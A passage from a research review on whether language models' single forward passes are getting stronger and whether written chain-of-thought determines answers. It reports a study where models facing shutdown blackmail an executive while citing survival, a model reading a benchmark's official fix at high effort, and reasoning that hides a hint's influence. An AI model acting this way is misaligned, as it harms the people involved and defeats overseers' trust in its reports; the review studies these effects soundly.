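One possible explanation is that the newer model generated less unnecessary reasoning. Many models now let users set the reasoning effort, which changes how much the model writes without changing its weights. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On those tasks, a developer could make the reasoning much shorter without improving the forward pass, and the same circuits would run fewer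 times.

The newer model may also have done more computation in each forward pass. GPT-5.2 used almost nine times fewer tokens on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI calculated that the cost fell only about threefold, so each token was nearly three times as expensive. Either a larger network or a higher profit margin would explain the higher price. Epoch AI also notes that models' ability to reason in a single pass appears to be growing exponentially, apparently for reasons other than RL. Tests of accuracy without chain of thought measure that ability more directly than token counts do.

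If the output became shorter because training removed waste, it should contain less repetition and fewer unnecessary checks but keep the essential intermediate results. If single forward passes became stronger, the model should also be able to skip some of those results, for example by writing 47 × 68 = 3196 without the partial products. Total token counts cannot distinguish these cases, and both could have contributed to the fall from 43 million to 5 million tokens.

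### Accuracy by reasoning effort in 2026

Effort settings don't change a model's weights, so they show the effect of longer output without any guess about the base model. The gains in recent models can still be large. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. That is about 23 points per tenfold increase in tokens, close to the slope Ord found on MATH level 5 for a much older model.

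The benefit of more reasoning effort depends heavily on the task. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 problems that combine several skills, places models on an ability scale where the leaderboard spans about three units. Between medium and high effort, models gained an average of 0.26 units on logical reasoning but only 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge and on spatial and intuitive problems. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 units between low and high effort. GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 units from its highest setting.

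*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found a similar pattern across 151 test runs. It divided the accuracy gained from reasoning by the increase in tokens. This ratio was highest on AIME 2025, where later steps depend on earlier ones, and low on MMLU-Pro, which the paper classifies as knowledge recall. This fits the idea that written reasoning helps most when a problem needs sequential work. That explanation is less certain than the pattern, because an instruction-following benchmark also had a high ratio, and the paper counted it as sequential only when interpreting the results.

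A small gain may also mean that there was little left to improve. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models had to identify the meaning of a word in a sentence. More effort raised GPT-5.5's score from 95.0% to 95.6%, and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano's from 77.0% to 84.3%. GPT-5.5 could already do at low effort most of what GPT-5 Nano needed extra text to do.

Some null results come from effort settings that barely change the length of the output. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, found no gain from high effort for GPT-5.6 Terra, but that setting used only 12% more tokens. Even if scores rose 20 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, 12% more would add about one point. The confidence interval for the measured change ran from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 0.7.

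### Errors that begin with the image

Longer reasoning seems to help much less when a model misreads a picture. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved visual perception far less than it improved performance on text and symbolic tasks.

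A plausible reason is that written reasoning can only build on what the forward passes have extracted from the image. If they detect three mugs without steam when there are four, careful reasoning that starts from three will still be wrong. The model can attend to the image again at each new token, but the same perceptual mechanisms may repeat the mistake.

The 73% figure describes the errors on this benchmark. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so their choice of questions partly determined which weaknesses appeared. The best models were 96% to 98% accurate on a single try.

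Perceptual failures can be more persistent, and simply trying again often fails to correct them. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models three attempts at each of 2,876 visual questions that people could answer easily. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of all the questions and only 27.5% of the counting questions correctly at least once. The benchmark excluded questions that models already found easy, which lowers these scores, and the study did not vary reasoning effort.

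Reasoning can help on some tasks with images. Ho and Berg found almost no improvement on GeoBench, where models guess the location of a photograph, but a notable improvement on VPCT, which tests physical reasoning about pictures. Reasoning models also barely improved on a creative-writing benchmark without images, perhaps because developers cannot easily check answers and reward good ones during training.

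### Depth, retries and checking

An accuracy curve can rise for different reasons. Suppose each problem needs a certain number of sequential steps, and a model solves it once its output is long enough to hold them. If the required lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of output length.

If the model makes repeated short attempts and can recognise a correct answer, a problem with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of being solved after ten independent attempts and a 96% chance after thirty. Averaged over problems with widely varying success rates, accuracy again rises in nearly a straight line. But the attempts could have run in parallel, so the extra tokens add no necessary serial depth.

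Experimenters could separate these cases by comparing one long attempt with several short ones that use the same total number of tokens. *InfoOrgBench* includes part of such a test. Combining three runs by consensus or majority vote changed the average score by −0.2 or +0.5 points, while using the correct answers to pick the best run added 4.5 points. Retries on this benchmark therefore helped only with a reliable way to choose between them.

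Checking also uses a large share of the extra tokens. Sun and colleagues counted Claude Sonnet 5's verification steps on Terminal-Bench, where models complete tasks by typing computer commands. At higher effort, the average rose from 6.6 to 12.3 steps on tasks the model solved at both settings and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both, so the additional checking did not change the outcome of those tasks.

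Higher effort can help a model look up the answer instead of working it out. In a programming benchmark whose files included the project's history, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at very high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. On a plot of accuracy against tokens for the original benchmark, that advantage would have looked like a gain from reasoning.

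A gain from longer output also doesn't rule out stronger forward passes. In the earlier example of a hundred-step chain, slightly more accurate steps raised the success rate from 37% to 90%. If the base model never writes more than ten steps, both it and the trained model fail at that length. Ord's method then counts all 90 points as a gain from longer output, although 53 of them depend on the more accurate steps.

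## Is the single forward pass itself getting stronger?

Researchers can test whether forward passes have improved by stopping models from writing anything before their answers. If accuracy without chain of thought (no-CoT accuracy) rises from one model to the next, longer output cannot be the cause. In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ran this test on 21 models for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*.

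### Answering at once

Greenblatt used two sets of problems. One contains 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and most of the others from Hungarian high-school contests. The other contains 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

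where // means division rounded down. Five of the six operations here have to happen in order. Multiplying −35 by 23 gives −805, dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting that from 133 gives 2,034. Only the 133 can come from a separate calculation at the same time.

Each prompt began with ten example problems with answers but no working, and the model had to reply with just a number. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the competition problems this way, and 90.6% when it could use 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

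When Greenblatt stated each problem five times, Opus 4.5 correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105), but not the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight). The octopus problem may have been easier to answer immediately because it has a standard formula.

Memorised answers can look like computation inside a forward pass. On past AIME papers and the MATH benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% without reasoning, and its accuracy was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. Greenblatt took this as a sign of memorisation and excluded those problems. On the 907 problems, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose.

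This check has a weakness, because Opus 4.5 estimated the difficulty itself and might rate problems it can already answer as easy. But its ratings did not track its success on the AIME, so they cannot simply reflect what it can answer. The generated arithmetic is even more reliable, since a model is very unlikely to have seen the same expressions in training.

### Differences between model families

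The table gives no-CoT accuracy for some of the models. The arithmetic columns come from a sample of 600 expressions.

| Model | Arithmetic, stated once | Arithmetic, stated ten times | Competition problems, stated once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 28.2% |
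| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 13.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 is not, yet their scores are almost identical when they have to answer immediately. With 600 expressions, the sampling error on the difference is about plus or minus four points. Reasoning training could therefore have produced a small gain that the test missed, but nothing close to the 31-point gap between GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5.

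The comparison would be much more informative if OpenAI had disclosed the base models. If GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 share a base, reasoning training barely improved arithmetic within a single forward pass. If GPT-5.1 has a smaller or otherwise weaker base, training may have improved its single-pass arithmetic enough to compensate.

Forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately may also understate what its forward passes can do. RL rewards attempts in which the model writes before answering, so the model gets little practice at answering immediately. Prompt format can also affect accuracy a great deal, so a low score may partly reflect the format. In a later experiment, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic number of an element and the age at which someone died. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 84.7% when the question appeared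 five times.

The formats also differed between companies. Greenblatt could start the reply with "Answer:" for Anthropic's models, but had to put that word at the end of the question for OpenAI's. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked as wrong any response that contained reasoning. Small differences in results between model families therefore mean little.

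Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 score about the same as GPT-5.1 on arithmetic but 7 to 11 points higher on the competition problems. They may know more mathematics or have seen more of these problems. Greenblatt reports the difficulty check only for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so the arithmetic scores are the better guide for other models.

### Filler tokens and repeated problems

Opus 4.5 gains the same six points on the competition problems with the problem stated five times, with 300 words of the dummy text "lorem ipsum", or with a count from 1 to 300.

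A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the longer prompt might help only by signaling that a correct answer is expected. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then leaving it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as its no-filler baseline. When the prompt included filler but called it a distraction, the model scored 51.1%, so the improvement must come from the extra positions.

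In the arithmetic example, the network could use one filler position to work out 77 − (−56) and another to multiply −35 by 23. Attention heads in a later layer could then collect both results. With only a few positions after the end of the expression, the network has to fit these calculations into the same activations, where they may interfere with each other.

Filler adds almost no depth, so if layer 40 produces the 1,836, only the layers above it can use that number. More parallel work can still help with a problem that looks serial. For example, a network could compute answers for several possible values of an intermediate result, then select one once it has the true value. But longer filler soon stops helping. Opus 4.5 scored 50.5% on the competition problems with a count to 100, 51.5% with a count to 1,000 and 50.2% with a count to 3,000, so a shortage of positions explains only a small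 part of its failures.

Repeating the problem also helps because a transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The start of a question is therefore processed without the end, but every token in a second copy can draw on the complete question. This may explain why some models benefit from repeats but hardly at all from filler. GPT-5.2's arithmetic score rose from 25.0% to 33.3% with ten copies of the problem, but only to 26.2% when the filler was a count to 100.

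Earlier research had found that models released before 2024 could not benefit from filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt's results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are consistent with this, since adding filler or repeating the problem changed their scores on the competition problems by half a point or less. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was the first model with a measurable gain, rising from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released later that year, rose from 20.9% to 26.1%.

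GPT-4 had the same extra positions, so the newer models must have learned to use them better. The forward pass has improved, but reasoning training is unlikely to be the cause. Both of those Claude models came out before OpenAI released o1. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 can both write long reasoning, but they show no clear gain from filler or repeats.

### Looking up one fact to find another

Arithmetic tests how well a pass calculates. Researchers also ask two-hop questions, where one fact depends on another, and require an immediate answer. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

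Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions of this kind from award winners, US states, chemical elements and ages at death. With a count to 300 as filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4 and 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop and three-hop scores fell to 46% and 18%.

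Missing knowledge explains very little of this difficulty. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right, and it got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4's 3.9% on three-hop questions is therefore no better than guessing, and Opus 4's 7% is only slightly better.

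Models seem to struggle to use one remembered fact to find the next. With the problem stated five times, Opus 4.5 correctly added two remembered numbers 85.7% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can recall the element.

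Opus 4.5 did far better when the prompt contained tables of all the facts it needed. With repeats, it correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions. So it has enough layers for several dependent steps. A plausible explanation for the difference is that attention heads in many layers can search the prompt, while a fact in the model's weights may be available only in certain layers. If the model finds the first answer after the layers that hold the second fact, it can't use that fact.

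Models may be able to answer questions about real facts by a shortcut, since the first and last links of a chain may have appeared together in their training data. Balesni and colleagues, whose study Greenblatt discusses, avoided this by fine-tuning models on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models failed to combine two newly learned facts. This experiment is cleaner, but it probably understates what models can do with ordinary knowledge. A fact from pretraining may have appeared in thousands of documents, and the network may have stored it in more places than a fact learned in brief fine-tuning.

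Gemini 3 Pro's results are also less reliable than the others because of the workaround for its reasoning. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning had substantially inflated them at a little under 10%. The near-chance scores on four-hop questions are evidence against such inflation, because hidden reasoning should have raised them.

### GPT-6 Astra

The largest improvement came in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 77% on a set of competition problems. GPT-5.2 had scored 27% on Greenblatt's problems nine months earlier. The two sets are almost certainly the same, because the newer benchmark is called "ryan_math" and has 897 problems, which is Greenblatt's 907 minus the ten examples in the prompt. Filler also helped Astra more than it had helped Opus 4.5. A count to 500 raised Astra's score by 12.4 points.

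Astra's estimated time horizon on the same tests is roughly 15 to 40 minutes, meaning that without written reasoning it has an even chance of solving a task that takes a person that long. The estimate is fragile because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve reliably. The first fit gave 2.5 hours. The researchers got 19 minutes when they added ten imaginary benchmarks of long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and 9 minutes when they instead removed the benchmarks it had nearly solved.

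Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without an error, but solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine sudoku's rules with arithmetic. People usually solve such puzzles by trying a number, following its consequences and going back if it fails, which a single pass has little room to do.

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani at first suspected that Astra had trained on the test problems. To check, Subramani wrote new questions and gave 24 prompts to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each. One group of questions started from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Successive questions in the group identified the city less directly.

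| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Accuracy falls with each added link, a pattern that memorisation would not easily produce. Subramani used few prompts and did not choose them systematically, so the percentages are only a rough guide to Astra's limits. But the gap between the models is too large to be an accident of sampling, and Astra did at least as well as the other model on every prompt.

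Astra's architecture may have contributed. According to press reports that OpenAI has not confirmed, Astra is a looped transformer. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, explains the design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs each token through 22 layers and then through the same 22 again. The model can therefore use a fact stored in the weights of layer 5 at the 5th step and again at the 27th. Subramani suggests that being able to recall facts a second time could make looping especially useful for multi-hop questions, even though Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

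Raschka considers looping likely but attributes Astra's overall performance mostly to better training methods and data. These explanations are compatible, since a looped network still has to learn to use its second round. Subramani's explanation better accounts for the sudden improvement on chains of facts, but it depends on an architecture that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect.

### Pretraining, scale and reinforcement learning

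The extension reading is right that forward passes have become stronger. In a single pass, models in 2026 can do calculations and connect facts that GPT-4 could not. But most of the evidence points to causes other than reasoning training.

Model size appears to matter a great deal for no-CoT ability. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 within about two months of each other, and all three can write long reasoning. Without it, they scored 12.5%, 36.8% and 46.8% on arithmetic, respectively. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but their prices suggest that Haiku is the smallest and Opus the largest. Haiku 4.5 also scored below GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning training, and this suggests that such training is not the main source of no-CoT ability.

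The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its presumed base, Sonnet 3.6, the pair Ord used. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Sonnet 3.6 scored 21.2% without reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 23.3%, a difference within sampling error. On MATH level 5, where both models could write out their work, Ord found a total gain of 34 points between them. The two sets of problems differ, but the contrast fits Epoch AI's impression that RL does not add steps within a forward pass.

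Later RL may have done more to strengthen single forward passes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an early reasoning model, and developers have since greatly increased the amount of RL. This training can strengthen any forward pass that contributes to a correct answer, and the improvement could carry over to answers the model gives without generating reasoning.

Opus 4.5 is also evidence that size does not explain everything. It costs a third as much as Opus 4, which led one reader of Greenblatt's work to suggest that it is a smaller model. It does worse than Opus 4 on two-hop questions, as a smaller model might if it stores fewer facts, but it scores 45% on the competition problems, compared with 37% for Opus 4. If it is smaller, better training must have made up for the lost size in mathematics, which could have come from better pretraining data, imitation of a stronger model, or RL.

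Pretraining and scale are therefore the best-supported explanation for most of the growth up to the end of 2025, with a smaller and uncertain contribution from RL. Astra's result is harder to attribute because several things probably changed at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company trains its reasoning models with RL, but Astra probably also differs from its predecessors in architecture and pretraining. Its 77% is therefore good evidence of how much a single pass can now do, but almost no evidence of which training stage made that possible.

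## Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

A model that can solve a problem in a single forward pass may still write out several lines of reasoning first. The answer may depend on those lines, or it might have been the same without them. Researchers usually test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

### Load-bearing text and faithful text

Text can push a model towards an answer while leaving out the real reason for it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each found a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first part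 of the chain, and sampled 100 completions. The more of the chain they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The text therefore influenced the answer even when the model could not see the hint, although it was not faithful, because it omitted the hint.

Text can also be faithful to the model's computation without affecting the answer. In an example from Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a model writes that someone buys 3 more apples, for a total of 5 + 3 = 8. When the experimenters change the line to 5 + 7 = 12, the model still continues, "So she has 8 apples total." The answer did not depend on the line, but if the network got 8 by adding 5 and 3, the original line described the computation correctly.

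*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes two extremes for a chain that consists of a question, one step and a solution. In perfect step-by-step reasoning, the solution depends only on the written step, while in perfect skip-step reasoning it depends only on the question. Both can produce exactly the same text, so correct steps are weak evidence of either.

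### Truncation and hints in 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran some of the first systematic tests, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. In a separate test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. Writing out the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

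Rewording the chain made little difference to accuracy, so its phrasing probably did not contain useful hidden information. How much the model relied on the text was a poor guide to how much the text improved accuracy. A set of logic questions ranked second for reliance, but written reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one percentage point.

Other researchers in 2023 planted a bias in the prompt, for example by making (A) the correct answer to every worked example. Models often followed the bias and wrote a justification that never mentioned it. Anthropic later ran hint tests on reasoning models, and Jia and Mu report that such models admit to using a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but the comparison used only one kind of hint and one benchmark.

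Hint tests measure whether the text names a particular cause, so they provide little evidence about whether the answer depends on the text. The professor experiment shows that these two things can differ greatly. Macar and colleagues found that the hint's influence built up gradually over many sentences, and that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. They call this nudged reasoning. The model still worked through the question in writing, but the hint biased which facts it recalled and how often it reconsidered.

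### Corrupting one step

In September 2026, Jia and Mu published a much larger test of whether errors in the written reasoning carry over into the answer. They started with problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one of the steps, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They did not ask for the answer in a new turn because the model might then have started again from the question.

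The main model was Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. On GSM8K, the school word problems, the researchers changed a number or an operator in the chain of reasoning. On MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted one of five kinds of wrong statement, such as a confident assertion of the wrong option or a reversed conclusion. They made these changes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain, which gave 21,238 continuations. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer in Gemma and two other models.

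| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy on the three benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so errors carried through more often where its accuracy was lower. But GSM8K was also the only benchmark with changed numbers. To separate the effect of task difficulty from that of error type, Jia and Mu inserted wrong statements into GSM8K solutions and changed numbers in multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task.

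| Corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Wrong statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors carried through to the answer more often on the harder task, 16 times as often for changed numbers and about three times as often for wrong statements. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, Jia and Mu attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error.

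The regression understates how much the type of corruption matters. On multistep arithmetic, changed numbers carried through 46 percentage points more often than wrong statements. Only 939 continuations on that task had changed numbers, so this difference had little effect on the overall result. Jia and Mu's explanation is that a changed number damages a calculation directly but is mostly irrelevant on logic and counting tasks.

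The study's best evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the question format and kinds of corruption were the same. Errors inserted into the reasoning carried through to the answer in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts.

### How the scoring affects the result

When Gemma recovered from an error, another language model judged whether Gemma had silently ignored the error or noticed and corrected it. Jia and Mu tried four versions of the judge's instructions, and the share of recoveries labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%. The experiment therefore can't show how often Gemma noticed the errors.

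The share of errors that carried through could not have changed, because the judge reassessed only the other cases. A check by two human annotators is more informative. They agreed on all 500 cases about whether the error had carried through. But in a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, they put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers wrong when the answers were words or letters. The annotators' rates were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so difficulty still has an effect, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

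### Ignoring an error is not ignoring the text

Llama-3.1-8B needed written reasoning to solve most GSM8K problems, but one wrong line usually didn't change its answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), the model solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. In Jia and Mu's experiment, a corrupted step carried through to the same model's answer only 12.4% of the time. Jia and Mu describe written reasoning on easy tasks as decorative, which goes too far for GSM8K.

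A model can recover from an altered step because the question and the earlier steps are still in the context, and the model can still write more. If an experimenter changes 47 × 60 = 2820 to 2720, a later forward pass can redo the multiplication. Recovery is much harder when one pass cannot redo the altered step, which may be why errors so often carry through to the answer on harder problems.

Late errors in Gemma's reasoning also carried through less often than early ones, in 22.5% of cases compared with 33.5%. This may be because the correct lines before a late error already contain most of what the model needs.

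### The reasoning-trained model

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the most resistant of the three models overall. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking that it acquired through RL, but DeepSeek made this model by SFT distillation from R1. The smaller model therefore learned the habit by imitating R1, where RL may well have produced it.

The experiment also left out the underlying Qwen model, so some of the resistance may have been there before distillation. Jia and Mu corrupted the solution that the distilled model writes after its long reasoning, not the reasoning itself. If that reasoning was still in the model's context, the model needed only to copy the right value from it. The result is good evidence that this model resists errors in its final write-up, but weak evidence about what RL does.

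A stronger design would apply the same corruptions to a base model, a distilled version and an RL-trained version. Jia and Mu tried to compare Gemma with its base model, but the base model produced properly structured steps at most 22% of the time.

### Editing activations instead of words

Changing a word in the written reasoning also makes it inconsistent, and the model may react to the inconsistency. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) therefore compared text editing with activation patching on the same problems. The prompts listed facts about invented words, and the model had to follow a chain of two to six look-ups, writing down the result of each. For every step, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane prepared an alternative result that led to a different, known final answer.

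The patching test kept the written word the same but replaced its activations at one layer with those from a run in which the model had written the alternative. With Qwen3-4B, patching at layer 8 changed the final answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for patching a random position, 83% for patching the original fact in the prompt, and 88.2% for editing the text.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on written steps. That may be right, but patching could also understate this dependence, because a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the layers below, where later passes can still use it. Either way, the answer depended on most of the written steps in this task.

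Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results do not show the same effect of difficulty as Jia and Mu's. Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79% however many look-ups the problem required, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 68.4% with two look-ups to 29.7% with six. The scoring may explain part of this difference. Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted only the predicted one. The model can reach that answer only by completing all the remaining look-ups correctly, so a weak model could depend on the changed step and still give an answer that isn't counted.

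Extra look-ups also make a problem longer without making any single step harder. If the result depends on whether a forward pass can replace a damaged step, a flat result for Qwen3-4B is not surprising.

### Resampling a sentence

Both kinds of editing use content that the experimenters chose. Resampling lets the model write its own alternative. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a chain just before a sentence, generated 100 new continuations, and compared their final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original. For a sentence S,

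importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. If there are two possible answers and replacing a sentence raises the chance of the correct one from 50% to 80%, that sentence's importance is about 0.19.

Bogdan and colleagues used the same 14-billion-parameter distilled model as in the professor experiment. They chose ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that went back to reconsider, were consistently more important than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An 8-billion-parameter distilled model showed a similar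 pattern.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model switched to converting the number to decimal. It calculated 419,430, which has 19 binary digits.

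Forcing an immediate answer after sentence 13 misses that sentence's importance, because the model has chosen a good method but has not yet carried it out. Calculations appear to matter most by this measure, but have low importance under resampling. These results are compatible because once the model has decided to convert 66666 to decimal, nearly every continuation will contain the same calculation, so replacing one sentence of it changes little. Later passes may still use the calculated number.

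In another solution, an expression of doubt changed what the model did next, but an earlier counting error still determined the answer. The problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it got a difference of 89 instead of 90. Writing "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made a later sentence about going through each step again 32 percentage points more likely.

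### Deleted ideas that return

Resampling a sentence only once can make it look unimportant because the model writes the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore remove the idea each time it reappears. They call the number of removals needed before it stops reappearing its resilience, and they measure importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

Macar and colleagues applied this method to a test in which a model manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

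Sentences that made plans stood out as more important when sentences were removed repeatedly, whereas all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important after a single removal. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," stopped reappearing after about one to four removals and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, that roughly equals moving a 50% chance by two to four percentage points. Survival appeared as a reason in the written reasoning, but stating it had almost no effect on what the models did.

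Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten insertions changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model had generated them itself, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. In slides for a 2026 conference, they suggest that the model treats text it didn't generate as an error or as irrelevant, and then ignores or overwrites it.

This is a reasonable objection to corruption tests, but it seems weaker for mathematics. In the blackmail test, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten insertions and 11.4% of resampled ones. On mathematics problems, it ignored handwritten insertions less often than resampled ones (9.2% versus 32.3%). The repeated-removal results also come from a decision task, which may need little calculation, so they can't show which steps of a mathematical solution are indispensable.

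### Answers that are available before the text gives them

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the network while the model is still writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the model's final choice from its activations partway through its reasoning. They also interrupted the model and made it answer, and asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

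On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the text showed any conclusion. In 215 of 522 responses from R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the eventual answer stayed above 90%.

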